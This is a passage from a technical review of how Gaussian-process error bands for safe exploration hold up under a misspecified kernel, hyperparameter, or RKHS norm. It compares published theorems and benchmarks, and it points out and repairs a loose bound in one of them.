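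The algorithm may use past data in any way to switch kernels after each trial, so all N bands have to hold at once. Ketabati Augustinsson and Bridges give each band a failure probability of δ/N, so the total is at most δ. They start from the 2010 formula of Srinivas and colleagues, in which the logarithm is cubed, so dividing δ by N raises the scaling factor substantially. In the background section's example of that formula, a library of 100 kernels would roughly double the factor, to about 2,340. The standard bound would avoid most of this increase. Their regret bound also grows with √N, because the proof adds up the uncertainty of all N models.

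They study regret rather than safety, but their simultaneous bands would justify taking the intersection in a safe-exploration algorithm. The library doesn't protect against a wrong kernel the way the envelope does. Each of its kernels is assumed to give a valid band, and the choice among them affects how quickly the search learns. Ketabati Augustinsson and Bridges explicitly exclude functions that the library cannot represent.

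### Bounding the average error instead

Beckers, Umlauft and Hirche (2018), in *Mean Square Prediction Error of Misspecified Gaussian Process Models*, take the Bayesian view that f is a draw from a GP with an unknown kernel. The engineer predicts with some other kernel. The prediction at x is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights h = (K + λI)⁻¹k(x) from the engineer's kernel. If k\* is the true kernel and K\* its matrix, the mean squared error is

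k\*(x, x) − 2 hᵀk\*(x) + hᵀ(K\* + λI)h.

The weights are known and the unknown kernel values enter the formula only linearly, so for a finite list of fully specified kernels, the engineer can evaluate the formula once per candidate and take the maximum. In the three-kernel example, the squared-exponential kernel's prediction at input 1 has a mean squared error of 0.12 if that kernel is right, 0.13 if the Matérn kernel is right, and 4.4 if the periodic kernel is right, which is 38 times the model's own estimate.

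The method of Beckers and colleagues also allows a range for each hyperparameter. Their Theorem 1 bounds the error by replacing each kernel value with its largest possible value where a larger value raises the error, and with zero where a smaller value raises it. Theorem 2 gives a tighter bound by using the smallest possible value instead of zero. It requires kernels whose values increase with every hyperparameter, such as the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels, so that the extremes lie at the ends of the ranges and can be found without a numerical search. If the set contains only the correct kernel, the bound equals the ordinary posterior variance. For larger sets it is loose, because it can combine kernel values that no single kernel produces together.

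In their simulation, the true process had a Matérn kernel with a lengthscale of 5.2 and a signal standard deviation of 1.6. They fitted a squared-exponential model to ten measurements by maximizing the likelihood, which gave a lengthscale of 0.36 and a signal standard deviation of 0.32. The fitted signal variance was 25 times too small, so the model severely understated its error despite the short lengthscale. The bound stayed above the true error when the range extended 10% either side of the true Matérn values. It also did so when the range extended to three times those values, but it was looser.

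A mean squared error is weaker than a uniform error bound. If the engineer chose the inputs beforehand, the error at one input is Gaussian under these assumptions, and a band of two root-mean-square errors covers it about 95% of the time. To cover 1,000 grid points at once with at least 95% probability, adding up the failure probabilities gives a band of about 4.1 root-mean-square errors. In safe exploration, each input depends on earlier measurements, so this argument does not directly apply.

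Rivera (2026), in *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, splits the same error into the variance under the true kernel and an excess,

(h − h\*)ᵀ(K\* + λI)(h − h\*),

where h\* are the weights that the true kernel would give. The excess is never negative. Rivera shows that it tends to a positive constant, and so does not disappear with more data, when the two GPs are different enough to be perfectly distinguishable in principle. Rivera then estimates the error from data instead of taking a worst case. In simulations this improves coverage when the assumed smoothness is wrong, but it can overcorrect when the kernel is right.

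### Kernels close to the true one

All of these methods assume that the true kernel is in the set. Fiedler and colleagues (2021) relax this in their Theorem 5, which allows any true kernel k̃ that differs from the model's kernel k by at most ε̃ at every pair of inputs. Suppose that ‖f‖ ≤ B under k̃. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all x and after every number N of measurements,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β̃ √(σ²(x) + S²(x)) + C(x)‖y‖.

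The proof compares μ with the posterior mean under the true kernel k̃, which nobody can compute because k̃ is unknown. The standard bound limits the distance between f and that mean to a multiple of the posterior standard deviation under k̃. The theorem replaces each unknown quantity with an upper bound.

- **Inflated noise.** The determinant in β depends on the true kernel matrix, whose eigenvalues exceed those of K by at most Nε̃. Fiedler and colleagues therefore raise the noise variance in the determinant from λ to λ + Nε̃. In the standard bound, this means using det(I + (K + Nε̃I)/λ) and leaving the λ in front of the square root alone. Raising that one too would wrongly shrink the band.
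- **Inflated deviation.** The true posterior variance exceeds σ²(x) by at most S²(x) = ε̃ + √N ε̃‖h‖ + (√N ε̃ + ‖k(x)‖)·C(x).
- **Offset.** The two posterior means differ by at most C(x)‖y‖, where C(x) = (1/λ + ‖(K + λI)⁻¹‖)(‖k(x)‖ + √N ε̃) + ‖(K + λI)⁻¹‖√N ε̃. The main text prints K − λI in the last term, but the proof in the supplement has K + λI.

The offset doesn't vanish when ε̃ = 0, which is a serious flaw. The proof bounds the difference between two inverse matrices by the sum of their norms, which ignores how close the matrices are. With a squared-exponential kernel (ℓ = 1, v = 1), λ = 0.01 and a single measurement of 1.0 at input 0, the offset at input 0.5 is 89 even if the kernel is exactly right.

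This can be repaired. The difference between the inverses equals one inverse times the difference of the matrices times the other inverse, so its norm is at most (Nε̃/λ)·‖(K + λI)⁻¹‖. Using this in the proof gives

C(x) = ‖(K + λI)⁻¹‖ · [ (Nε̃/λ)(‖k(x)‖ + √N ε̃) + √N ε̃ ],

which is zero when ε̃ = 0. With ε̃ = 0.001 and β̃ held at 2, the half-width in the example falls from 107 to 1.20, compared with 0.96 for a known kernel.

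Work on approximate kernels uses estimates of this kind. *Active Quantum Kernel Acquisition for Gaussian Process Regression* (2026) treats kernel values that are themselves noisy measurements. It bounds the error in the weights on the data by a quantity proportional to the kernel error, if the kernel error is smaller than the noise variance. *Uniform approximation of common Gaussian process kernels using equispaced Fourier grids* (2023) bounds the error in the posterior mean in terms of the uniform kernel error.

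Even the repaired theorem is useful only for tiny errors. If the true lengthscale in the example is 1.1 instead of 1, ε̃ is 0.07 and the repaired offset is 6.7. For an unknown lengthscale, the methods of the previous section are much better because they use how the kernels differ, not just the largest difference.

Fiedler and colleagues tested the original theorem on the case that had failed in their lengthscale experiments, where the model used a lengthscale of 0.5 instead of 0.2. This time the band contained the function in every repetition. Its average half-width (which they call the width) was about 95 at δ = 0.1 and 97 at δ = 0.0001.

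A much narrower band was available without any data. Since |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖·√k̃(x, x), a norm of 2 confines f to between −2√v and 2√v, where v is the signal variance. The supplement doesn't give v for these runs. With the usual v = 1, the data-free half-width is 2, so the robust band was about 47 times as wide. Even v = 4, which the paper uses in a separate control example, would give a half-width of only 4. Full coverage is therefore no evidence that the theorem is useful here, and Fiedler and colleagues' phrase "some conservatism" understates how wide the band is.

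The printed formula would give an even wider band. With v = 1, the two kernels differ by up to 0.59, and with 50 measurements and λ = 0.5, the offset alone is well above 100. The reported average was probably computed with a smaller ε̃ or other settings.

A wrong kernel does not always cause a violation. In an experiment in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), a safe optimizer explored without violations although its kernel differed from the one that generated the reward. The paper provides no guarantee for this case.

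### Functions outside the assumed space

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, fix the kernel and relax the assumption about f. They assume that some function g in the kernel's RKHS, with ‖g‖ ≤ B, lies within ε of f at every input. The function f may have a much larger norm or not be in the RKHS.

Each measurement then equals g plus noise plus a deviation of at most ε. After t measurements, the deviations shift the posterior mean by at most ε√t·‖h‖. The posterior variance includes the noise that the weights let through, λ‖h‖², so ‖h‖ is at most σ(x)/√λ. This gives their Lemma 2, and with it a band for g:

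|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ (β + ε√t/√λ) σ(x).

Safe exploration needs a band for f, and f can lie ε below g, so the half-width must grow by another ε. Bogunovic and Krause can omit this term because they study regret, to which the difference between f and g adds at most 2ε per trial.

The allowance grows with the square root of the sample size. With ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, it adds 2.5 to β after 25 trials, 5 after 100 and 10 after 400. This does no harm at an input that the algorithm measures repeatedly, since σ(x) falls at about the same rate as the allowance grows and their product stays near ε. But at an untried input where σ(x) remains at 0.5, the added half-width rises from 1.25 after 25 trials to 5 after 400. Measurements inside the safe set can therefore widen the band at the inputs that SafeOpt might add to that set next.

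A user can avoid some of this growth by computing the allowance directly from the weights. The shift in the mean is a weighted sum of the deviations, so it is at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, Σ|hᵢ|. This bound never exceeds the allowance in Lemma 2. For the squared-exponential kernel in the three-kernel example, the weights at input 1 are −0.69 and 1.48. With ε = 0.05, the direct calculation gives an allowance of 0.11, while the lemma gives 0.24.

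Bogunovic and Krause's regret bound after T trials contains a term of order εT√γ, where γ is the maximum information gain. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid a term of order εT in general, so an algorithm with a misspecified model cannot be no-regret. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) removes the factor √γ, up to logarithmic factors. If γ = 100, this cuts the misspecification term to about a tenth.

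Their algorithm divides the input space into cubes and fits a separate model in each. When a cube has collected enough measurements, the algorithm splits it into smaller cubes. The allowance for misspecification then depends on the number of measurements in one cube instead of the total. This improvement requires a kernel with bounded eigenfunctions and with eigenvalues that shrink fast enough on small cubes, where the eigenvalues measure how much variation the kernel allows in each direction of function space. Matérn kernels satisfy both conditions.

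Splitting is awkward for safe exploration because a cube without measurements keeps its prior band. If the safety threshold is 0, no input in that cube can enter the safe set, however safe its neighbours across the boundary are.

Maran and Szepesvári also study fixed data sets with randomly drawn inputs. In this setting, for certain kernels with regular Fourier spectra, the factor multiplying ε grows only logarithmically as the regularization decreases, whereas a general argument gives a square root of the model's effective dimension. The result does not cover inputs that an algorithm chooses based on earlier measurements.

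### What the user has to know

| Method | Required knowledge | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | A list that contains a valid kernel, with a correct B for it | The whole function |
| Intersection or average | A correct B for every kernel on the list | The whole function |
| Ketabati Augustinsson and Bridges | One norm bound for all the warped kernels | The whole function, under every kernel in the library |
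| Beckers and colleagues | A set of kernels and hyperparameter ranges that contains the truth | The mean squared error at one input |
| Fiedler and colleagues, Theorem 5 | The distance ε̃ to the true kernel, and B under that kernel | The whole function |
| Bogunovic and Krause | The distance ε to the assumed function space, and B within it | The whole function, after adding ε |
| Maran and Szepesvári, adaptive search | The same ε and B, and a kernel with suitable eigenvalues | The function within each cube, after adding ε |

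All the bounds on the whole function also need R, the size of the noise.

The values of ε and B depend on each other. Bogunovic and Krause note that, for kernels flexible enough to approximate every continuous function, any ε above zero is achievable if B is large enough. An engineer can therefore choose a small ε and accept a large B, or the reverse, but has to know that the pair is valid for the function at hand.

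When only regret matters, the algorithm can run without knowing ε, as Bogunovic and Krause show with a second algorithm that measures where the posterior standard deviation is largest and eliminates inputs in phases. It achieves nearly the same regret and does not need ε as an input, because the true ε appears only in the analysis. A safe-exploration algorithm, however, has to decide whether an input is safe before trying it, so it needs a numerical value of ε in the band.

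## Deriving the hyperparameter range from a hyperprior

A worst-case bound is valid only if its hyperparameter range contains the true values, and the methods so far leave the engineer to choose that range by judgement. Most users don't state a range. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) describes the usual routine of choosing the hyperparameters by maximizing the marginal likelihood, then keeping them fixed while computing the bounds. This is risky when data are few, because a short lengthscale often fits the measurements about as well as a long one.

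Theorem 3.5 of Capone and colleagues turns a known range of lengthscales into a band, and they also propose a way to obtain that range. Before seeing any data, the user chooses a hyperprior, a probability distribution over the hyperparameters. The measurements then narrow this distribution.

### From a hyperprior to a box of lengthscales

The method assumes that the true lengthscales ϑ are drawn from the hyperprior p(ϑ) and that f is drawn from the GP with those lengthscales.

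1. Bayes' rule combines the hyperprior with the marginal likelihood of the measurements. The result is a posterior distribution over lengthscales, proportional to p(y | ϑ)·p(ϑ).
2. The user picks a tolerance δ and looks for two corners, ϑ′ and ϑ″, such that the box between them holds at least 1 − δ of the posterior. Among all such boxes, the method takes the one with the smallest distance between the corners.
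3. Theorem 3.5 then gives the band, with the posterior standard deviation computed at the short corner ϑ′.

By Theorem 3.7, this band contains the whole function with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − ρ). Here 1 − δ is the chance that the true lengthscales lie in the box, and 1 − ρ is the chance that the band contains the function if they do. With δ = ρ = 0.05, the probability is at least 90.25%.

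The theorem applies to a single data set, whereas SafeOpt recomputes its band after every trial. Over 50 trials, failure probabilities of up to 9.75% each add up to far more than 1, so the theorem gives no assurance for the whole run. To keep the total below 10%, each trial may fail with a probability of at most 0.2%, for example with δ = ρ = 0.001. The box must then hold 99.9% of the posterior, so it extends into the tails, where the shape of the hyperprior matters a great deal.

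### Computing the box

The user can integrate the posterior numerically when there are only one or two lengthscales. When there are more, Capone and colleagues sample from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. They then fit the box to the samples.

When a data set is so large that sampling becomes too slow, the alternative is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak and matched to its curvature there. A 1967 result by Šidák then gives a box, because the probability of the box under a normal distribution is at least the product of the probabilities that each hyperparameter lies within its side. The sides get longer as the number of hyperparameters grows. With 21 lengthscales, a signal variance and a noise variance, a 95% box whose sides have equal probability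 extends about 3.1 standard deviations either side of the peak along each axis, compared with 2.0 for a single hyperparameter.

The approximation also needs a posterior with a well-defined peak. On their largest data sets, Capone and colleagues found that the likelihood was often too flat, even with thousands of measurements. They therefore centred a normal hyperprior on the likelihood's maximum and made it narrow enough for the approximation to work. They acknowledge that a narrower hyperprior gives a less conservative box. Choosing the hyperprior this way is a sensible heuristic, but Theorem 3.7 requires a hyperprior that doesn't depend on the data.

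### Why not average over the posterior?

A fully Bayesian GP samples lengthscales from the same posterior, makes a prediction with each, and averages the predictions. The most probable lengthscales dominate this average, whereas an error bound based on the box has to hold for every lengthscale inside it.

In the background section's example, the measurement at input 0 is 1.0, the safety threshold is 0 and the untried input is 0.5. If the posterior puts 90% probability on a lengthscale of 2 and 10% on a lengthscale of 0.5, the averaged prediction at the untried input has mean 0.92 and standard deviation 0.37. The lower edge of a band of two standard deviations is then +0.18, so SafeOpt would try the input. A 95% box has to include both lengthscales, and its band uses the shorter one's standard deviation of 0.80. The lower edge then falls well below 0, so SafeOpt would not try the input.

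Both answers are reasonable. The chance that the input is unsafe is 2.3% when averaged over both lengthscales, which many users would accept, but it is 23% if the lengthscale is 0.5.

The box also takes less computation than the fully Bayesian GP, which needs a separate GP for every sampled lengthscale. Capone and colleagues expect the fully Bayesian mean and variance to lie within their bound in practice, and suggest that users could combine the two methods by predicting with the fully Bayesian mean and bounding its error with the box.

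### Regression benchmarks

Capone and colleagues set δ to 0.05 and compared their band with those of an ordinary GP, whose hyperparameters maximize the marginal likelihood, and a fully Bayesian GP. They used four data sets: Boston house prices (13 inputs), atmospheric CO₂ at Mauna Loa (one input), wine quality (11 inputs) and the torques of the Sarcos robot arm (21 inputs). They drew training and test points at random, 100 times for each setting except Sarcos, where they did so 10 times, and counted how often a test output fell outside the band.

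| Data set | Training points | Box method | Ordinary GP | Fully Bayesian GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 50 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Boston | 450 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Mauna Loa | 50 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Mauna Loa | 300 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Wine | 200 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Wine | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sarcos | 850 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Sarcos | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.98 | – |
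| Sarcos | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.97 | – |

All three methods use the fixed √2 standard deviations mentioned earlier (a factor of 2 in the paper's notation), so the experiment tests the choice of lengthscale, not the theorem's constant.

Both methods use the same factor and their bands have the same centre. For the squared-exponential kernel, the standard deviation at the short corner is never smaller than the ordinary GP's, so the box method's band contains the ordinary one and cannot miss more often. The table shows the size of the improvement, which is large for Boston with 50 points and even larger for Sarcos. It doesn't report the width of the bands, so it doesn't show how much wider the box method's bands are.

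The rates are also averages over test points. Even with a perfect Gaussian model of the outputs, 16% of them would fall more than √2 standard deviations from the mean, so the rate of 0.35 for Boston with 450 points is poor, and the rate of 0.01 for wine suggests a cautious bound. The Boston rate rises with more data, which is odd. A likely reason is that the standard deviation in the paper's formula covers only uncertainty about the function, which shrinks as data are added, while the test outputs also include noise, which doesn't shrink.

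### A robot arm with ten data points

The control experiment is closer to the intended use. Capone and colleagues simulated a motor-driven, one-link robot arm and steered it towards the origin after learning its dynamics from ten data points. They fitted a separate GP to each of the three state equations, for angle, angular velocity and torque. The controller's gains are proportional to the width of the bands, so it corrects errors more forcefully where the model's uncertainty is greater.

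For three equations, their Theorem 4.2 guarantees with probability at least (1 − δ)³(1 − ρ)³ that the tracking error eventually falls below a chosen limit and stays there. With δ = ρ = 0.05, this bound is 73.5%. In 100 simulations from random starting states with a limit of 1, the box method achieved the desired error, but the gains from the ordinary and fully Bayesian GPs did not.

This is good evidence that the two rival methods were overconfident. But the test favours wide bands, because a wider band gives higher gains and a smaller tracking error. Capone and colleagues do not report the motor voltage these gains required. In safe exploration, by contrast, a band that is too wide keeps safe inputs out of the safe set.

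### How much the hyperprior matters

In most of these experiments the hyperprior was uniform between fixed limits, so the method still started from a range, though a very wide one. For Boston, the lengthscales could lie between 0.1 and 100. With few data, both the limits and the shape of the hyperprior can determine which points are judged safe. Capone and colleagues describe such limits as very large, which suggests that they hardly matter, and that may be true when there is plenty of data.

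In the single-measurement example, the measurement is, under the model, a Gaussian draw with variance v + λ whatever the lengthscale is. It therefore contains no information about the lengthscale, and the posterior equals the hyperprior. Suppose the hyperprior is uniform from 0.1 to 100. The boxes from 0.1 to 95.0 and from 5.1 to 100 each hold 95% of it and are the same size, so the smallest-box rule does not determine which to use. With a factor of 2, the lower edge at input 0.5 is far below the threshold for the first box but about +0.70 for the second, so SafeOpt tries the input only with the second box.

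A uniform hyperprior on this scale also strongly favours smooth functions, giving lengthscales below 1 a probability of only 0.9%. A hyperprior that is uniform in the logarithm of the lengthscale can equally be called neutral, and gives them 33%. Its density is highest at short lengthscales, so the smallest 95% box starts at 0.1 and excludes the input.

For safety, a user could exclude the probability δ entirely from the long-lengthscale end of the posterior, which keeps the short lengthscales in the box. Theorem 3.7 allows this because it holds for any box with enough posterior probability. In the example, however, the short corner is then the lower limit of the hyperprior, so the engineer is again choosing a range by judgement.

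An outside test found uneven results. Liu and Kok (2025), in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, ran the box method on six data sets as a baseline for their own method. Where Capone and colleagues had given hyperparameter limits, they used them, and otherwise they borrowed limits from similar data sets. Their score is the average width of the band divided by the range of the outputs, with a steep exponential penalty if coverage falls short of the stated level. Lower is better. At the 99% level, the results were:

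| Data set | Box method | Ordinary GP interval |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic functions | 5.30 | 37.19 |
| Boston | 1.30 | 5.95 |
| Sarcos | 0.53 | 2.03 |
| Earthquakes | 8.41 | 6.13 |
| Mauna Loa CO₂ | 1,761.85 | 7.31 |
| Fuel consumption | 6.85 | 3.51 |

The box method did better on three data sets and worse on three, and the split was the same at the 95% and 90% levels. The earthquake score was 8.41 at all three levels, which means the band met its stated coverage but was more than eight times as wide as the range of the outputs.

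The CO₂ result is a different kind of failure. The scores at the three levels (1,761.85, 239.41 and 20.68) are consistent with a band that covered only about 84% of the test points, even though its average width was 1.1 times the range of the outputs. Capone and colleagues had no violations on this data set, but they used a kernel with 20 periodic components, which suits a seasonal series, while Liu and Kok used the squared-exponential kernel for every method. A posterior over lengthscales does not protect against choosing the wrong family of kernels.

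The Sarcos scores also suggest that the most extreme result in the earlier benchmarks, an ordinary GP missing 98% of the outputs in the 2022 experiment, is not typical for this data set. The score penalizes misses so heavily that an ordinary GP interval scoring 2.03 must have covered well over 80% of the outputs, unless it was extremely narrow. The 2022 experiment's narrower band of √2 standard deviations explains only a small part of the gap, and the rest probably comes from how the model was fitted or how it handled noise.

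### Coverage averaged over a prior

Fiedler and colleagues object that Bayesian guarantees give no assurance for a single fixed function, and this is also the main objection to Theorem 3.7. An unknown lengthscale makes the objection stronger, because the probability then averages over lengthscales drawn from the hyperprior as well as over functions.

Suppose the machine in the single-measurement example has a lengthscale of 0.5, and the engineer uses the uniform hyperprior and the box from 5.1 to 100. The band at input 0.5 then runs from about 0.70 to 1.27. For functions with a lengthscale of 0.5 that produce this measurement, the true value lies outside the band about 75% of the time and below the safety threshold 23% of the time. The theorem still holds because the hyperprior gives lengthscales of 0.5 or less a probability of only 0.4%, so the band could fail on every machine with such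 a lengthscale without violating the guarantee.

Capone and colleagues reply, as mentioned earlier, that a frequentist has no evident way to narrow down the hyperparameters. They are right about that, and an engineer who guesses the norm bound B and the range has no assurance either. But the lack of a frequentist method doesn't make the Bayesian one valid for a fixed function. The hyperprior replaces a hard assumption, that the lengthscale lies in a certain range, with a softer one about how often each lengthscale occurs. The second assumption may be easier to defend if the engineer has tuned many similar machines, but if the hyperprior is a convenient default, the 90% applies to an imaginary population of machines.

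### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

The population can consist of real tasks. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) uses measurements from related tasks, such as the same robot under different operating conditions, and assumes that the earlier tasks and the new one are independent draws from the same process. A prior fitted to the earlier tasks then describes frequencies that the engineer has observed.

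The method first chooses one lengthscale and one signal variance. To test each candidate setting, it fits the GP to the first few measurements from each earlier task, predicts the remaining ones and checks coverage at 20 confidence levels between 80% and 100%. It repeats this for every possible split of the sequence, since the model has to be reliable at every stage of a search. Among the settings that reach the stated coverage every time, it picks the one with the smallest average standard deviation.

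Each check requires many GP fits, so Rothfuss and colleagues use a frontier search to reduce the number of checks. Coverage and width both rise with the signal variance and fall with the lengthscale, although the fall in coverage with lengthscale is only an empirical regularity. If a setting fails the coverage test, every setting with a longer lengthscale and a smaller variance should fail too. If a setting passes, every setting with a shorter lengthscale and a larger variance gives wider bounds than necessary. Each check therefore rules out a corner of the search area. The search needs at most 81 checks to get within a sixteenth of the maximum possible error, while a grid needs 289.

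The second stage learns a more informative prior with F-PACOH, a method from Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues' *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*. Neural networks supply the prior mean and the kernel. Training fits this prior to the earlier tasks while penalizing departures from the simple GP found in the first stage, so the prior stays close to that GP where the earlier tasks offer little information. Rothfuss and colleagues call the simple GP a hyper-prior, although it is a single choice of hyperparameters rather than a distribution over them.

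The experiments used two families of synthetic functions and a simulation of the Argus, a high-precision linear robot for inspecting computer-chip wafers. The robot task was to tune three controller gains to keep the position error small without causing damaging vibrations. The earlier data came from 20 tasks of 400 measurements each, with step sizes from 10 micrometres to 10 millimetres. On new tasks, SafeOpt and a more goal-directed variant called GoOSE found good gains much faster with the learned prior than with the simple GP, and neither violated the constraint. In a separate check on a grid of hyperparameters, every setting that passed the coverage test led to 200 iterations without a violation, which supports the selection rule.

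These are the most encouraging results for deriving hyperparameters from data, but the sample is small. Each method ran on at least four new tasks, with five random seeds per task. If 20 independent runs contain no violation, the true violation rate per run could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and runs on the same task aren't fully independent.

Rothfuss and colleagues collected the earlier data by running SafeOpt with conservative hyperparameters, which somebody still had to choose. The resulting measurements are all from safe inputs, so the coverage test doesn't check the model's predictions beyond the safety boundary. The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail to ensure safety if there are too few data or if the new task differs systematically from the old ones.

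### Calibrating the band on held-out data

Another approach drops the hyperprior and adjusts the band until it fits held-out data. *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes* (Capone, Hirche and Pleiss, 2023) splits the measurements into a training set and a calibration set, and predicts with the usual posterior mean. For the edge of the band, it computes a second standard deviation with its own hyperparameters, chosen to make the band as narrow as possible while the required share of calibration points lies below the edge. Earlier methods only rescaled the original standard deviation. Changing the lengthscale as well lets the band take a different shape far from the data.

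Their Theorem 5.4 states that the coverage of each edge is within 1/(N + 1) of its target, where N is the number of calibration points. With 100 points, the error is at most about one percentage point. The method can move smoothly between confidence levels only if the standard deviation shrinks as the lengthscale grows. The matrix argument given earlier for γ = 1 proves that this always holds for the squared-exponential kernel.

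On seven benchmark data sets, the calibrated bands were much narrower than the rescaled ones and had almost the same calibration error. For Boston house prices, the calibrated 95% intervals had an average width of 0.76, compared with 1.4 after rescaling and 7.4 for the uncalibrated GP.

The paper's supplement also compares the method with the box method, using bands meant to contain all the data:

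| Data set | Violation rate, calibrated | Violation rate, box | Width, calibrated | Width, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.0038 | 0.0002 | 1.2 | 28.3 |
| Fuel consumption | 0.0040 | 0.0065 | 1.7 | 24.1 |
| Wine | 0.0007 | 0.0010 | 4.7 | 24.8 |

The box method's bands are 5 to 24 times as wide, and on two of the three data sets they fail slightly more often. Capone, Hirche and Pleiss say the box method depends heavily on the prior and conclude that a frequentist approach seems more adequate for uniform error bounds. Capone and Hirche had argued for a Bayesian approach a year earlier.

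"Frequentist" means something different here than in the dispute over Theorem 3.7. Theorem 5.4 needs no prior over functions, but its probability averages over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data. A band with 99% coverage in this sense can fail everywhere in a region that contains 1% of the data. SafeOpt chooses its own inputs and moves towards regions where it has no data, so the theorem does not cover the decision to enlarge the safe set.

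Calibration can also increase the lengthscale, which is dangerous in safe exploration. In two Bayesian optimization experiments without safety constraints, the calibrated lengthscales were typically shorter than the maximum-likelihood ones on the Ackley function, which has many local optima, and longer on the smoother Rosenbrock function. The longer lengthscales made the search less thorough, which only slowed the discovery of the best input somewhat. In safe exploration, they would narrow the error band at untried inputs based on calibration points from regions already explored.

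## Estimating the function's norm from data

An engineer who has chosen a kernel and its hyperparameters still needs a bound B on the function's RKHS norm, which is the hardest input to supply. The quadrotor team could choose a lengthscale by judgement because it is a distance along a familiar axis, but the RKHS norm has no such everyday meaning.

### Why engineering knowledge rarely gives a number

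In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the RKHS norm to see whether engineers could use any of them. For any kernel, the norm is the largest of a set of lower bounds, each computed from exact function values at finitely many inputs. For continuous kernels on a bounded domain, it is also a weighted sum of squared coefficients in a special basis. For stationary kernels, it is the integral over frequencies used in Bull's lemma. These formulas show what the norm penalizes, but evaluating them requires knowing f. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that, except in trivial cases, nobody can currently derive a numerical upper bound on the norm from realistic assumptions.

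The exponential kernel with a single input is a simple exception. On an interval from a to b, the squared norm is

‖f‖² = ½(f(a)² + f(b)²) + (1/2θ) ∫ f(x)² dx + (θ/2) ∫ f′(x)² dx.

Suppose the engineer knows that f stays between −1 and 1 on the interval [0, 1] and that its slope never exceeds 5 in magnitude. With θ = 0.5, the squared norm is at most 1 + 1 + 6.25 = 8.25, so B = 2.9 is valid. Smoother kernels require more knowledge. The Matérn kernel from the quadrotor experiments needs a limit on the second derivative, and the squared-exponential kernel needs limits on every derivative. Few engineers know how fast the slope of a performance function can change. Those who know a limit on the slope itself can base safety on it directly, without a kernel.

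### What a wrong norm does to SafeOpt

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often the error band fails when β is guessed. They generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 under a squared-exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 0.14, and drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements for each function. With β fixed at 2, the band missed part of the function in 27% of data sets on average. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, which is possible only if the band failed more than 80% of the time for at least one function.

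They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function of norm 10, starting from random safe inputs. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and the safety threshold was slightly below the function's average value, so much of the domain was unsafe. With β fixed at 2, 2,862 runs tried an unsafe input. When they computed β from the standard bound with δ = 0.01 and the correct norm, no run did. When they used a norm of 2.5 in the bound, 1,338 runs did, or 13%, although δ allows only 1%.

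The paper's summary table shows that these are the worst results among 100 functions:

| Setting | Unsafe runs, worst function | Unsafe runs, average | Search never started |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 28.62% | 3.95% | 1.93% |
| B = 2.5 | 13.38% | 0.86% | 3.16% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |

The average failure rate for B = 2.5 is below the permitted 1%, so someone who checked only the average over functions would have accepted a norm that is a quarter of the correct value. But the engineer's machine may be the one that fails 13% of the time. A very large B isn't a good solution either, because doubling the correct value stopped more than two thirds of the searches before they began.

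### Why a fitted function's norm is only a lower bound

The obvious way to estimate the function's norm is to fit a function to the measurements and use the norm of the fit. Suppose first that there is no noise. The interpolant s is the posterior mean with λ = 0, and it passes through every measurement. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains that s has the smallest norm of all functions in the RKHS that do so. The true function also passes through every measurement, so its norm is at least as large as that of s.

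Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give the geometric version of this argument. The interpolant is the orthogonal projection of f onto the functions that one can build from bumps at the measured inputs. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖².

The first term is yᵀK⁻¹y, which we can compute from the data. The second is the squared norm of the unseen part of f, a function that is zero at every measured input. In the background section, a function made of two opposite bumps a tenth of a lengthscale apart had a norm of about 20. A single measurement at the first centre gives an interpolant with a norm of 1, and the interpolant's norm rises to about 20 only after a second measurement at the other centre.

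A finite data set alone cannot give an upper bound on the function's norm B. Adding a large enough multiple of a nonzero function that is zero at every measured input makes the norm arbitrarily large without changing the data. Every method that estimates an upper bound on B therefore needs an assumption about how the function behaves at unmeasured inputs.

With noisy measurements, the interpolant's norm can exceed the function's norm, so it is no longer a lower bound. Suppose f is zero everywhere and two measurements a tenth of a lengthscale apart have errors of +0.1 and −0.1. The interpolant then has a norm of 2.0, and the ordinary posterior mean with λ = 0.01 has a norm of 0.67, but the true norm is 0. More data does not necessarily fix this. *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (2025) uses the variance that noise causes to derive lower bounds on the interpolant's error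 in norms of this kind.

### Random functions that match the data

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates thousands of random functions that match the measurements up to noise but otherwise vary freely, and computes the norm of each. B must be at least the average of these norms plus a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true average. For a test function of norm 1, the required B fell from 5.71 after 5 measurements to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

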